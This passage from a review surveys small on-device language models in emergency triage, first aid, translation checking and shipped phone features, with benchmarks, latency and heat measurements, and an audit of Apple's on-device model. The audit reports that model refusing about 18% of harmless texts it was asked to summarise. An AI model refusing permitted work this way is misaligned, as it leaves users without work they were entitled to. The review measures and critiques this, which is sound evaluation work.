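In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tested models on 2,083 real emergency cases, a fifth of them held back for the final test. For each patient, the model received the history, vital signs, age, sex and race. It had to assign one of five urgency levels, name three suitable medical specialties and name the three most likely diagnoses. The models ran on a server and were trained at 16-bit precision, so the trial doesn't show how fast they would run on an edge device or how compression would affect them there.

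The table gives the percentage of exact matches for urgency and the average share of matching entries for the other two tasks. For tuned models, it shows the best result from three fine-tuning methods on each task.

| Model | Urgency | Specialties | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 65.3 | 69.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 | 49.8 | 34.5 |
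| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 64.3 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 65.7 | 75.2 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.7 | 71.0 | 74.4 |

After tuning, the 1B model did as well as Mistral 7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at assigning urgency, a task with five possible answers. On diagnoses, which the model has to recall from an enormous range, it was still 16 points behind tuned Mistral and 21 behind Claude. The capacity studies would predict this result. A sub-2B model can learn to sort cases into a few categories, but some of the diagnoses may not be in its weights.

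The comparison doesn't cleanly test that explanation, because another language model judged whether two diagnoses meant the same thing, while a program could check the urgency level exactly. The reference specialties also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tuned models had been trained to reproduce Claude's choices.

Extracting facts from a patient's record falls between these tasks, because the possible answers are not limited to a fixed set but the correct one is in the text. The closest evidence comes from larger models. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports 91.1% accuracy for Qwen3 4B on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored only 50.4%, slightly above the 45.4% of a simple text-matching rule. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models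 for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a study of clinical notes, tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Whether a 1B model can reliably find a drug dose in a record therefore remains open.

### Missed emergencies

In Zhang and colleagues' data, 46% of patients had urgency level 2 and 45% had level 3, so always answering "level 2" would be right 46% of the time. Before tuning, both sub-2B models were less accurate than that.

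Zhang and colleagues also report a more lenient score that counts an answer as correct if it is one level too urgent, except that level 1 requires an exact match. On this measure the tuned 1B model scored 79.1% and Claude 82.5%. Given the share of cases at each level, always answering "level 2" would score about 91%, higher than any model in the study, but would miss every patient who needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

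The test set included 33 such patients. Tuned Mistral 7B recognised 8 of them and Claude recognised none. Zhang and colleagues published these counts only for those two models. The tuned 1B model's average accuracy was within half a point of Mistral's, but that average does not show how many of the 33 it would have missed.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 4 to 120 billion parameters with nurses' decisions on 353 visits to a children's emergency department. When Qwen2.5 7B read the original triage notes, it disagreed with the nurse in 59.4% of cases but rated the child as less urgent than the nurse did in only 6.0%. When it read a short summary instead, total disagreement fell to 51.7%, but the share of children rated as less urgent rose to 20.7%. Choosing between the two set-ups by overall agreement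 would therefore have favoured the summaries, even though they more than tripled the share of children the model underrated.

Nurses' decisions are an imperfect standard too. Aljohani and colleagues cite one study in which staff assigned the correct level in 34.1% of children's visits, and another in which they recognised about 66% of high-urgency adults. A model trained on such decisions can learn to repeat the mistakes.

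### An illustration with rare emergencies

Emergencies are usually a small share of the cases on a general health app or at a village clinic, which affects how an error rate should be interpreted. In a hypothetical example, a device screens 1,000 cases, of which 2% are urgent. It has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of urgent cases) and a specificity of 90% (it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged).

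| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The device misses 2 of the 20 emergencies and raises 98 false alarms, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about one in six, are real. Its accuracy is 90%. A device that never raised an alarm would miss all 20 emergencies but have an accuracy of 98%.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm would catch more emergencies and add more false alarms. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates this choice into an estimate of the probability that the patient needs emergency care and a judgment about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If p is the probability, the device should raise an alarm when

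p × harm of a missed emergency > (1 − p) × harm of a false alarm.

If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 2% risk. Hospitals deliberately accept false alarms in their stroke and sepsis protocols for this reason, but language models used for triage generally make the same trade-off without anyone specifying how much worse a missed emergency is. Applying the rule on a phone would also require a model that can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Shen's tests suggest that simply asking a sub-2B model for a number won't be enough.

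### First aid without a network

The most complete trial close to the size limit is in first aid. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) fine-tuned a 4-bit Gemma 2B on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. The model has slightly more than two billion parameters if embeddings are included. It answered 41 new questions, such as what to do when ten minutes of firm pressure haven't slowed the bleeding from a forearm. A medical professional had checked the reference answers against Australian and New Zealand guidelines.

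Four much larger models graded every answer from 0 to 5 without being told which configuration had produced it. A 5 meant that an untrained person could follow the answer without help. The graders also checked for twelve dangerous instructions, including pulling out an embedded object and giving water to an unconscious person. An answer containing any of these could score at most 1.

| Configuration | Mean score | Dangerous, by at least one grader | Dangerous, by all four |
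|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 16 of 41 | 6 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 9 of 41 | 4 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, checks its own answer | 2.32 | 9 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, sees a similar training example | 2.51 | 8 of 41 | 4 of 41 |
| Original, sees a similar training example | 1.39 | 19 of 41 | 6 of 41 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but even the best configuration gave advice that at least one grader considered dangerous on about a fifth of the questions. It never received a 5, the score given to every reference answer. On the 11 life-threatening situations, the fine-tuned model scored 1.98, below its overall average of 2.34. The medical professional rated ten answers from each of four configurations without knowing their source. The fine-tuned model received 2.30 in this rating, and 2 of its 10 answers contained a dangerous instruction.

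In the self-check, the model made a second pass and labelled its own answer safe or unsafe. If the label was "unsafe", a fixed message replaced the answer and told the user to keep the person still and watch their breathing. At least one grader objected to 9 answers both with and without the check. The number of answers that every grader objected to fell from 4 to 2, but with 41 questions that drop is too small to mean much. The check gave the model no new information, so it was unlikely to catch dangerous instructions that the model had failed to recognise when writing the answer.

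Facts missing from the training answers probably explain part of the low scores. Salvi and colleagues searched the 4,441 answers for details that the grading required. Only three answers mentioned the 30:2 ratio of chest compressions to breaths, and none mentioned two other required details. Showing the model a similar example from the same collection couldn't supply facts that the collection lacked, and the gain of 0.17 points could have been due to chance.

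Some of the answers graded "dangerous" may also reflect differences between countries' first-aid guidelines. The Australian and New Zealand guidelines call for back blows and then chest thrusts when someone is choking, so the grading penalised abdominal thrusts, which first-aid courses in the United States teach. A developer has to decide which country's advice the model should give before anyone can count its errors.

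Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 4 made no measurable difference (2.32 against 2.34). The model was fine-tuned on the 4-bit weights, which may have helped it adapt to the rounding. On a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the first text appeared after 6.9 seconds and the full answer after 14.9 seconds, averaged over ten questions. This test measured only speed, so someone would still need to grade the phone's own answers before relying on the scores above.

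### Losing track of a patient's details

People rarely put everything a first-aid or health assistant needs to know into one message. A woman might mention in her first message that she is 34 weeks pregnant and ask about a severe headache four messages later. Her pregnancy makes the headache a warning sign, which the model can recognize only if it still takes the first message into account.

*Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) compared two models for a maternal-health assistant intended for places with poor connections, such as rural Nigeria. One was a 4-bit Qwen3.5 0.8B, and the other was Google's mobile version of Gemma 4 E2B, which uses a mixture of low precisions. The test used 45 conversations with 312 turns in total. A language model scored how well each system used facts from earlier in the conversation, from 0 to 4, without being told which system it was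 grading.

| | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Use of earlier facts (0 to 4) | 2.18 | 3.89 |
| Choice and use of tools (−5 to 5) | 2.98 | 2.67 |
| Time per turn | 7.8 s | 16.8 s |
| Peak memory | 1.69 GB | 4.23 GB |

Qwen was faster, smaller and slightly better with tools than Gemma, but it often lost track of the conversation. Its scores also varied widely between conversations, with a standard deviation of 1.48 compared with Gemma's 0.32, so a developer who tried only a few conversations could easily get a good impression of it. The measurements come from an Android emulator. On an emulated phone with 4 GB of memory, Gemma failed to start, and Qwen had not finished its first answer with retrieved passages after ten minutes.

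Okenla and colleagues chose Gemma for the next stage, in which clinicians rated its answers to 150 separate questions. They accepted 147 and flagged one for a critical error. Gemma also answered nine requests on a real 6 GB Samsung phone, with a median time of 14.3 seconds. Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total, so these results don't show how well a model under two billion would do. Qwen had answered the same 150 questions, but the clinicians didn't rate its answers, so its rate of critical errors is unknown.

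### Critical errors in translation

People also commonly use translation apps on phones without a connection. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sub-2B models can detect critical errors in English-to-German translations. A critical error changes the meaning, for example by turning 5 mg into 50 mg, dropping a "not" or naming the wrong person. The model reads the original and the translation and labels the pair "error" or "no error".

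The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of errors the model flags, FN the errors it misses, FP its false alarms and TN the correct translations it accepts, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Always choosing the more common label can raise accuracy but not MCC. Two of the test sets, WMT21 and WMT22, come from an annual translation competition, and the third, SynCED, has equal numbers of good and faulty translations.

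| Model | Preparation | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 12 examples in the prompt | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 12 examples | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12 examples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 examples | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 examples | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 1B | fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

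Chopra and colleagues conclude that performance rises steeply up to about one billion parameters and then levels off. Their results support this only for fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which reached 85% of the average MCC of fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B. With examples in the prompt, Gemma reached only about half, and Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size, was close to chance on all three sets. They give no fine-tuned results for the other three models, so their results don't show whether a 0.6B model would also have come close after the same training.

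Some of the published scores can't be right as they stand. For fine-tuned Gemma on SynCED, the paper reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98 for faulty translations and 0.81 for correct ones. With 500 translations of each kind, an F1 of 0.98 allows at most about 20 mistakes in total, so the other score must also be about 0.98. For fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on WMT22, the F1 of 0.83 for correct translations would limit the score for faulty ones to about 0.29, but the paper reports 0.62. Perhaps the WMT22 test used only part of the data.

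Gemma's scores on WMT22 are consistent with each other. Only 951 of the 17,280 translations (5.5%) contained a critical error. The F1 scores suggest that the fine-tuned model missed roughly half of these errors, and that about three quarters of the translations it flagged had no critical error. A traveller could not assume that a translation was safe because the model had not flagged it.

LFM2-350M and Qwen3 0.6B mostly missed wrong numbers and names, although Chopra and colleagues give no rates. Missing these errors is particularly serious because the German sentence still reads well. The researchers describe Llama 3.2 1B as more reliable on such errors, but without examples in the prompt, its scores on SynCED are nearly the same as those of a model that labels every translation faulty. Such a model would catch every wrong number but could not distinguish correct translations from faulty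 ones. Qwen3 1.7B did best across the error types.

The tests ran at 16-bit precision on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory. Checking one sentence took 0.25 seconds with Gemma 3 1B, 0.37 with LFM2-350M, 0.9 with Qwen3 0.6B and 1.1 with Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen3 1.7B, the best detector, took 2.4 seconds, about ten times as long as Gemma. It also used 6.4 GB of memory when processing 16 sentences at once, more than many phones could spare. A 4-bit copy would fit more easily, but it would need its own test on numbers and names.

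## Observation of phones and shipped products

A model tested on a server usually has all the time, power and memory it needs. A phone limits all three, and its owner may not wait more than a minute for an answer. These limits determine which models an app can use and how long they can run for each question.

### Time and memory on an iPhone

For its phone benchmark, Artificial Analysis worked with Liquid AI, which timed the models on an iPhone 17 Pro. All the model files use 4 bits or fewer per parameter. Each model read a 1,024-token prompt and generated 256 tokens. The scores, out of 100, are averages over five tests of tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. A dash marks a figure missing from the August 2026 launch results.

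| Model | Score, 16,000-token limit | Score, one-minute limit | Time for 256 tokens | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | – | 0.9 s | – |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | – | 2.9 s | – |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 s | – |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 s | 2.3 GB |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 s | 4.0 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 61 | 14 | over 25 s | 6.9 GB |

Only the first two models have fewer than two billion parameters. Both are fast enough for conversation, and the smallest models in the set needed 0.4 GB of memory. MiniCPM5-1B's score of 45 overstates its ability, because the factual test gives about 50 points to a model that declines to answer nearly every question. If the 4-bit version declines as often as the 16-bit version, declining accounts for about 10 of its 45 points.

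Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* compares MiniCPM5-1B with the company's own LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct on a prompt twice as long. MiniCPM5-1B took 3.47 seconds. The Liquid AI model took 4.12 seconds, a difference few users would notice, and scored 9 points higher on a mathematics test. Artificial Analysis checked the timing method, but Liquid AI ran the accuracy comparison itself, using the same files on data-centre processors.

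Speed also depends on how much text the model has to take into account. When Liquid AI increased the input from 256 to 4,096 tokens on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, Granite 4.0 H 350M kept 78% of its generation speed. Granite 4.0 350M, a model of the same size with a different design, kept only 34%, a difference that a short demonstration would not show.

A small parameter count doesn't guarantee low memory use. Software Mansion's *Memory Usage* gives Llama 3.2 1B's peak use on an iPhone 17 Pro as 3.1 GB for the standard version and 2.4 and 2.8 GB for two quantised ones. Artificial Analysis measured 2.3 GB on the same phone for LFM2.5-2.6B, which has about twice as many parameters but ran on different software. A model may also not run properly even if its weights fit in memory. All 41 files in the phone benchmark nominally met its 8 GB limit, but 8 didn't run properly on the iPhone.

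### When an answer doesn't finish

Under the one-minute limit, Nanbeige4.2-3B loses its joint first place and scores 18. Artificial Analysis calculated how many tokens each model can generate in 60 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to read the prompt, and cut off the model's answers at that point. Nanbeige generates 14 tokens per second, so its limit is about 850 tokens. Most of its responses are cut off before the reasoning finishes, and a response without a final answer counts as wrong.

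LFM2.5-8B-A1B came first because its mixture-of-experts design makes it fast enough to finish more answers. LFM2-2.6B-Exp came second with 45, and Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning off came third with 44.

The main ranking allows 16,000 tokens, which would take about 19 minutes to generate at Nanbeige's speed. Artificial Analysis itself calls this limit lenient and notes that phone apps often allow a context of fewer than 4,000 tokens. Long reasoning wasn't always necessary for a high score. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 E4B scored within two points of Qwen3.5 9B but generated 5.2 million tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with Qwen's 74.5 million.

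MiniCPM5-1B read the prompt and generated 256 tokens in 2.9 seconds, so it generates at least 88 tokens per second, or about 5,300 in a minute. A sub-2B model that answers directly will rarely reach that limit, but one that reasons at length might, and its published accuracy would then overstate its accuracy on the phone.

A model that generates text faster can still take as long to answer if it writes more. In Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), a reviewer tried preview versions of Google's next built-in phone models, based on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. The "Fast" version averaged 19 tokens per second, twice the speed of the current Nano 3, but it often wrote 50% more text, so it took about as long to finish. The reviewer estimated these speeds from character counts over a few prompts.

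One of those prompts shows that the extra text can improve accuracy. When asked to solve 3x + 27 = 48 without writing any steps, Nano 3 gave only the answer, x = 8, which is wrong. Both Nano 4 versions wrote out the steps despite the instruction and got the correct answer, x = 7.

### What heat does to speed

Liquid AI publishes a timing only if the phone's temperature was acceptable before each run, so these timings are for a rested phone rather than one in continuous use. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains that phones have no fans, so the system slows the processor when the case gets hot.

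*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown with a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each device generated the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs.

| Device | Speed after repeated runs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 23.7 tokens per second | down about 40% within three runs |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | about 10 tokens per second | down about 15% over 20 runs |
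| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H accelerator | 6.9 tokens per second | almost none |

Within a one-minute limit, the model could generate about 2,400 tokens on a cool iPhone 16 Pro and 1,400 on a hot one. It could generate only about 415 on the Raspberry Pi, but the Pi drew less than 2 watts and ran at the same speed every time.

With greedy decoding, the length of the essay in this experiment was stable across runs on each device but differed between devices. It was 564 tokens on the Raspberry Pi, 646 on the Samsung phone, 819 on the iPhone and 1,789 on a laptop. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how the software splits text into tokens and formats the prompt. The devices also used different 4-bit conversions of the weights, which could have contributed. Whatever the cause, a developer would need to test each set-up separately.

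*EnerInfer* (2026) ran the same model without pauses on a phone whose case was already at 37 °C. At the default settings, the phone reached its heat threshold after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. Lower processor and memory speeds extended this to 165 seconds and 1,784 tokens. A controller that could slow the phone further kept the case below 42 °C for over 350 seconds.

Heat slows the models, which leaves less time for a second attempt or a check, but these experiments show no sign that it makes individual answers less accurate. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* suggests that a hot phone could switch to a smaller model or shorten its answers. An app that did this might get a question wrong after half an hour of use that it would have answered correctly when the phone was cool.

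### A word game with a 0.6-billion-parameter model

Published accounts of sub-2B models in finished apps are rare. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of work on Palabrita, an Android game in which players guess a hidden word. The game offers Qwen3 0.6B for phones with at least 2 GB of memory and Gemma 4 E2B for those with at least 8 GB. The Qwen file takes up 614 MB, which implies about 8 bits per parameter. Oliveira was the only developer and reconstructed the work from 204 saved code changes, so the failure rates below are a developer's estimates, not results from a controlled test.

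In the first design, the model generated the whole puzzle in Portuguese, English or Spanish. It had to produce a word of a given length, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints, all in JSON. Most early responses wrapped the JSON in formatting marks that the parser couldn't read. Adding instructions not to use the marks reduced the problem to 20–30% of responses. The models also translated the field names, for example writing "dicas" instead of "hints". Oliveira added code that strips the marks and recognises each field by its content instead of its name.

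Better parsing couldn't fix words with the wrong number of letters, which appeared in 30–50% of Palabrita's early puzzles. For example, the model gave the seven-letter "ventana" when the prompt asked for five letters. Counting letters is hard for a language model, probably because it processes tokens and not single letters. All three Gemini Nano models in the Android Authority test also miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Emphatic instructions and an example of a rejected word reduced Palabrita's length errors to 10–15%, which was still too many because the game can't work with the wrong word.

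Retries lengthened the wait. The game generated seven puzzles before a new player could start, which took one to three minutes at an average of 2.5 attempts per usable puzzle. Oliveira gives two times for a single puzzle, 5–7 seconds and 15–30 seconds. The shorter time fits the total better, since seven puzzles at 2.5 attempts each and 6 seconds per attempt take 105 seconds.

Quality also declined during a session. In about 15 sessions of manual testing, Qwen's hints became repetitive after roughly three puzzles and Gemma's after five to seven. The app therefore started a new session every five puzzles, but this also removed the model's record of which words the app had rejected and why.

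Oliveira eventually stopped letting the model choose the words, which eliminated errors in them. The game now picks words from a checked list, and the model only writes three short hints, which takes one or two seconds. If the model fails, the game shows fixed hints such as the number of letters.

Some hints may still be wrong, because software can easily check whether a hint contains the hidden word but not whether the hint is true. Oliveira calls Qwen's hints adequate but reports no error rate. That may be good enough for a game, where a misleading hint wastes one guess. The same design would be harder to use for open questions, because a developer can prepare a harmless fallback for a word puzzle but not a correct answer to every question about a drug dose.

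### An audit of the model in Apple devices

There appears to be no published independent audit of a shipped product known to use a sub-2B model. The closest is an audit of the model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested this model on a laptop through Apple's public interface. The audit doesn't cover Apple's specialised versions for tasks such as summarising, because outside developers can't access them.

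For comparison, Pandey and colleagues put the same questions to three open models of similar size. They counted an answer as confident if the model's stated confidence was at least 80 out of 100. They don't report the numerical precision of any of the models in the main text.

| | Apple, about 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
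| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Confident and wrong, factual questions | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Invented answers, false premises | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Refusals, harmless texts | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries supported by the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

On the factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8, but its ECE implies that only about 29% of its answers were right. Its confidence barely varied and was slightly higher, on average, for wrong answers than for right ones. Shen found a similar pattern in sub-2B models. The grading required an exact match after minor clean-up, so a correct answer with an extra word could count as wrong, which would lower the measured accuracy of all four models.

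Another test used 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. The Apple model declined or corrected the premise in 31% of cases and invented an answer in the other 69%, always with high confidence. It declined only one of 150 ordinary control questions, so it wasn't simply unable to recognise answerable ones.

The large gap between the Apple model and the other three may come from how the models were run rather than from the models themselves. The Apple model ran with guided decoding, Apple's form of constrained decoding, which can make it harder to decline, while the others answered through a server without it. The Apple model still declined in 34 cases, so the format did not prevent declining entirely, but only a repeat without the constraint would show how much it mattered. Pandey and colleagues repeated the test with sampling for the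 other three models, and their rates changed by at most 3.5 percentage points. This rules out greedy decoding as the explanation for the gap, but not the output format.

### Whether a user could spot the errors

Pandey and colleagues studied whether anything in a wrong answer might make a user suspicious. They collected 3,019 short, confident answers from the Apple model, of which 858 were right. They measured 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to predict from these features whether an answer was right.

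The classifier barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC was 0.55, where chance is 0.50, and a more flexible type of classifier reached 0.57. Both fell short of 0.60, the minimum the researchers had set for a useful filter. Part of the reason may be that short answers have few surface features to examine. For example, "1932" and "1937" have the same length and readability, and neither contains a hedge.

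The paper concludes that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than any other model's. Its figures don't quite support this, because the score for Gemma 3 4B was 0.54. Llama and Ministral scored higher, at 0.59 and 0.64. The number of invented answers is also inconsistent, because this sample includes 108 answers to false-premise questions, while the main results imply only 76.

The test covers the form of an answer, not its meaning. A user who knows something about the subject may recognise a wrong date or find it implausible, and one who doesn't can look it up. The audit shows that the answers lack visible warning signs, but it doesn't measure how often people believe the wrong ones, because Pandey and colleagues didn't test any users. The only warning sign they found that worked was disagreement between repeated answers, which a user can't see in a single reply.

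The audit is also hard to repeat exactly, because the researchers didn't record the version of the model or the operating system. If Apple changed the model in an update, nobody could tell from these results whether it had improved.

### Refusals and invented details in summaries

Language models judged 86% of the Apple model's summaries to be supported by the source, a higher share than for any of the other three models. But the Apple model refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless emails, news items and technical texts, and Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference.

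The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the 86% probably covers only the texts the model agreed to summarise. If so, about 70% of all 310 texts got a supported summary, compared with 81% for Gemma and 74% for Llama, which refused nothing. Which model is better depends on how much a refusal matters. In an inbox, a missing summary only means the user has to read the email, while a false one can mislead them. No human checked the judgments, though a second language model agreed with the first in 88% of cases.

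A second independent investigation, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, tested the Apple model for bias and included a sub-2B model for comparison. The nonprofit gave the Apple model 900 messages in which it was unclear which person a statement applied to. In 15% of cases, the summary invented a connection that wasn't in the message, and 72% of these inventions followed a stereotype. Gemma 3 1B, which has a third as many parameters, invented connections in only 6% of cases, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size for this kind of error.

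These rates don't describe everyday use. As AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* points out, the test messages were deliberately ambiguous, and most real ones are less so. AI Forensics also accessed the model through Apple's developer interface, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. If Apple's notification summaries use a specialised version, their error rate could be higher or lower.

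### False news alerts

The best-known errors of an on-device model in everyday use come from notification summaries, which combine several alerts into a short text on the phone's lock screen. In December 2024, users received a summary saying that BBC News had reported the suicide of Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing a health insurance executive. The BBC had not reported this. Another summary shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested".

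The software developer Simon Willison (2024) understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model wrote these summaries on the phone. That model is above the two-billion limit, but this kind of error matters for smaller models too. In the Netanyahu case, the input was correct, but shortening the headline removed the word that distinguished a legal order from an arrest. The phone then showed the summary under the name of a newspaper that readers trust.

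MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) reported in early January that the BBC had complained of repeated errors and demanded an urgent fix. According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, Apple first promised the BBC an update that would label the summaries more clearly as the work of Apple Intelligence. Until then, only a small icon had marked them. The clearer label would have identified the text as machine-written, but it would have appeared on correct and false summaries alike.

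Apple turned the summaries off on 16 January 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence*. The New York Times headline that Willison cites limits this to news notifications, so other apps could presumably still use the feature. The database also lists reports that Apple Intelligence marked scam messages as high priority. This error could be worse than a bad summary because it directs the user's attention to the scam.

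These cases don't give an error rate. MacRumors noted that Apple hadn't disclosed how many reports of inaccurate summaries it had received, and the total number of summaries isn't public. Even a low rate can produce many errors at this scale. If phones displayed 10 million news summaries a day and one in 100,000 was seriously false, there would be 100 false alerts a day. Journalists noticed the Mangione and Netanyahu alerts because they knew the original stories. They would be much less likely to hear about a wrong summary of a private message.

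Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* again reported odd results, some funny and some confusing.

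## Mitigation trials: resampling, abstaining and handing questions to a larger model

In the audit of Apple's 3-billion-parameter model, the only useful warning sign was disagreement between repeated answers. When an app detects such disagreement, it can decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. Generating the extra answers takes time and power, declining discards some right answers along with the wrong ones, and the larger model usually needs a connection.

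### Sampling several answers and comparing them

Researchers introduced self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one, to raise accuracy. An app can also check how closely the answers agree to decide whether to show one.

1. The app sends the model the same question k times with sampling switched on, because greedy decoding would return the same answer every time.
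2. It reduces each response to its final answer and groups those that match. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong in the same group, so the app needs a matching rule or a second model that compares meanings.
3. It divides the size of the largest group by k.
4. If the result reaches a threshold, the app shows that group's answer. Otherwise it declines or hands the question over.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model gives Canberra 55% and Sydney 40%, and the app shows an answer only when at least four of five samples match. It shows Canberra 26% of the time, Sydney 9% of the time and no answer otherwise. About three quarters of the answers it shows are right, compared with 55% for a single sample.

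The method works only if the model repeats wrong answers less consistently than right ones. If the model wrongly answers Sydney 90% of the time, the app will show Sydney 92% of the time, and taking more samples will raise that figure.

### Five samples from Apple's model

Pandey and colleagues tested the method on Apple's model with five samples per question. They compared agreement among the samples with signals that an app can read from a single response, including the ratio of hedging phrases to checking phrases in the model's reasoning. They couldn't test token probabilities because Apple's interface doesn't expose them. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

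| Signal | Factual questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Stated confidence and hedging combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped only with mathematics, perhaps because harder problems need longer working. Agreement was clearly better than the best single-response signal on both tasks.

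Pandey and colleagues then tuned a threshold on separate questions and made the software decline to answer when agreement fell below it. Their percentages for 103 factual questions correspond to these counts.

| | One answer | Five samples, declining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong, with high stated confidence | 59 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 74 |
| Coverage | 100% | 28.2% |
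| Selective accuracy | 42.7% | 82.8% |

Confident errors fell from 57.3% to 4.9% of all questions, but 20 of the 44 right answers were also lost. Declining 74 questions at random would have left about 17 wrong answers instead of 5, so the agreement helped identify wrong answers. The selective accuracy is based on only 29 answers, and its 95% interval is about 65% to 92%.

On 76 questions with a false premise, the number of invented answers fell from 57 to 2. Some of that drop reflects a general tendency to decline questions, since the method also declined 72% of the ordinary factual ones. If it had declined the false-premise questions at that rate, about 16 invented answers would have remained.

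Sampling five answers means generating about five times as many tokens as sampling one. Pandey and colleagues point out that a device can generate the answers in parallel, which makes the wait less than five times as long, and that an app can reserve the method for important questions. Memory is less of a problem, since five answers of 256 tokens would add only about 16 MB with Qwen3.5-2B's cache at 16 bits.

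### Whether agreement helps smaller models

Apple's model has at least 1.5 times as many parameters as any sub-2B model, and a weaker model could easily repeat its mistakes more often. In the stability experiments, Granite 3.1 2B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on more than half of the medical exam questions. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3 0.6B chose option A so often that its samples could agree on A regardless of the question.

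Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested agreement on a different task, sampling tool calls from Qwen2.5-1.5B and sending those with low agreement to a 7B model. When 31% of calls went to the larger model, 78.8% of 52 tasks succeeded, compared with 74.7% when the same share was chosen at random, a difference of about two tasks. Younesi also trained a classifier to predict failed calls from several signals, and removing agreement made almost no difference (AUROC 0.832 without it, 0.829 with it). This is much weaker support for agreement than the Apple result. A proper replication would put factual questions to a 1B or 2B model at the precision used on the phone and count right, wrong and declined answers.

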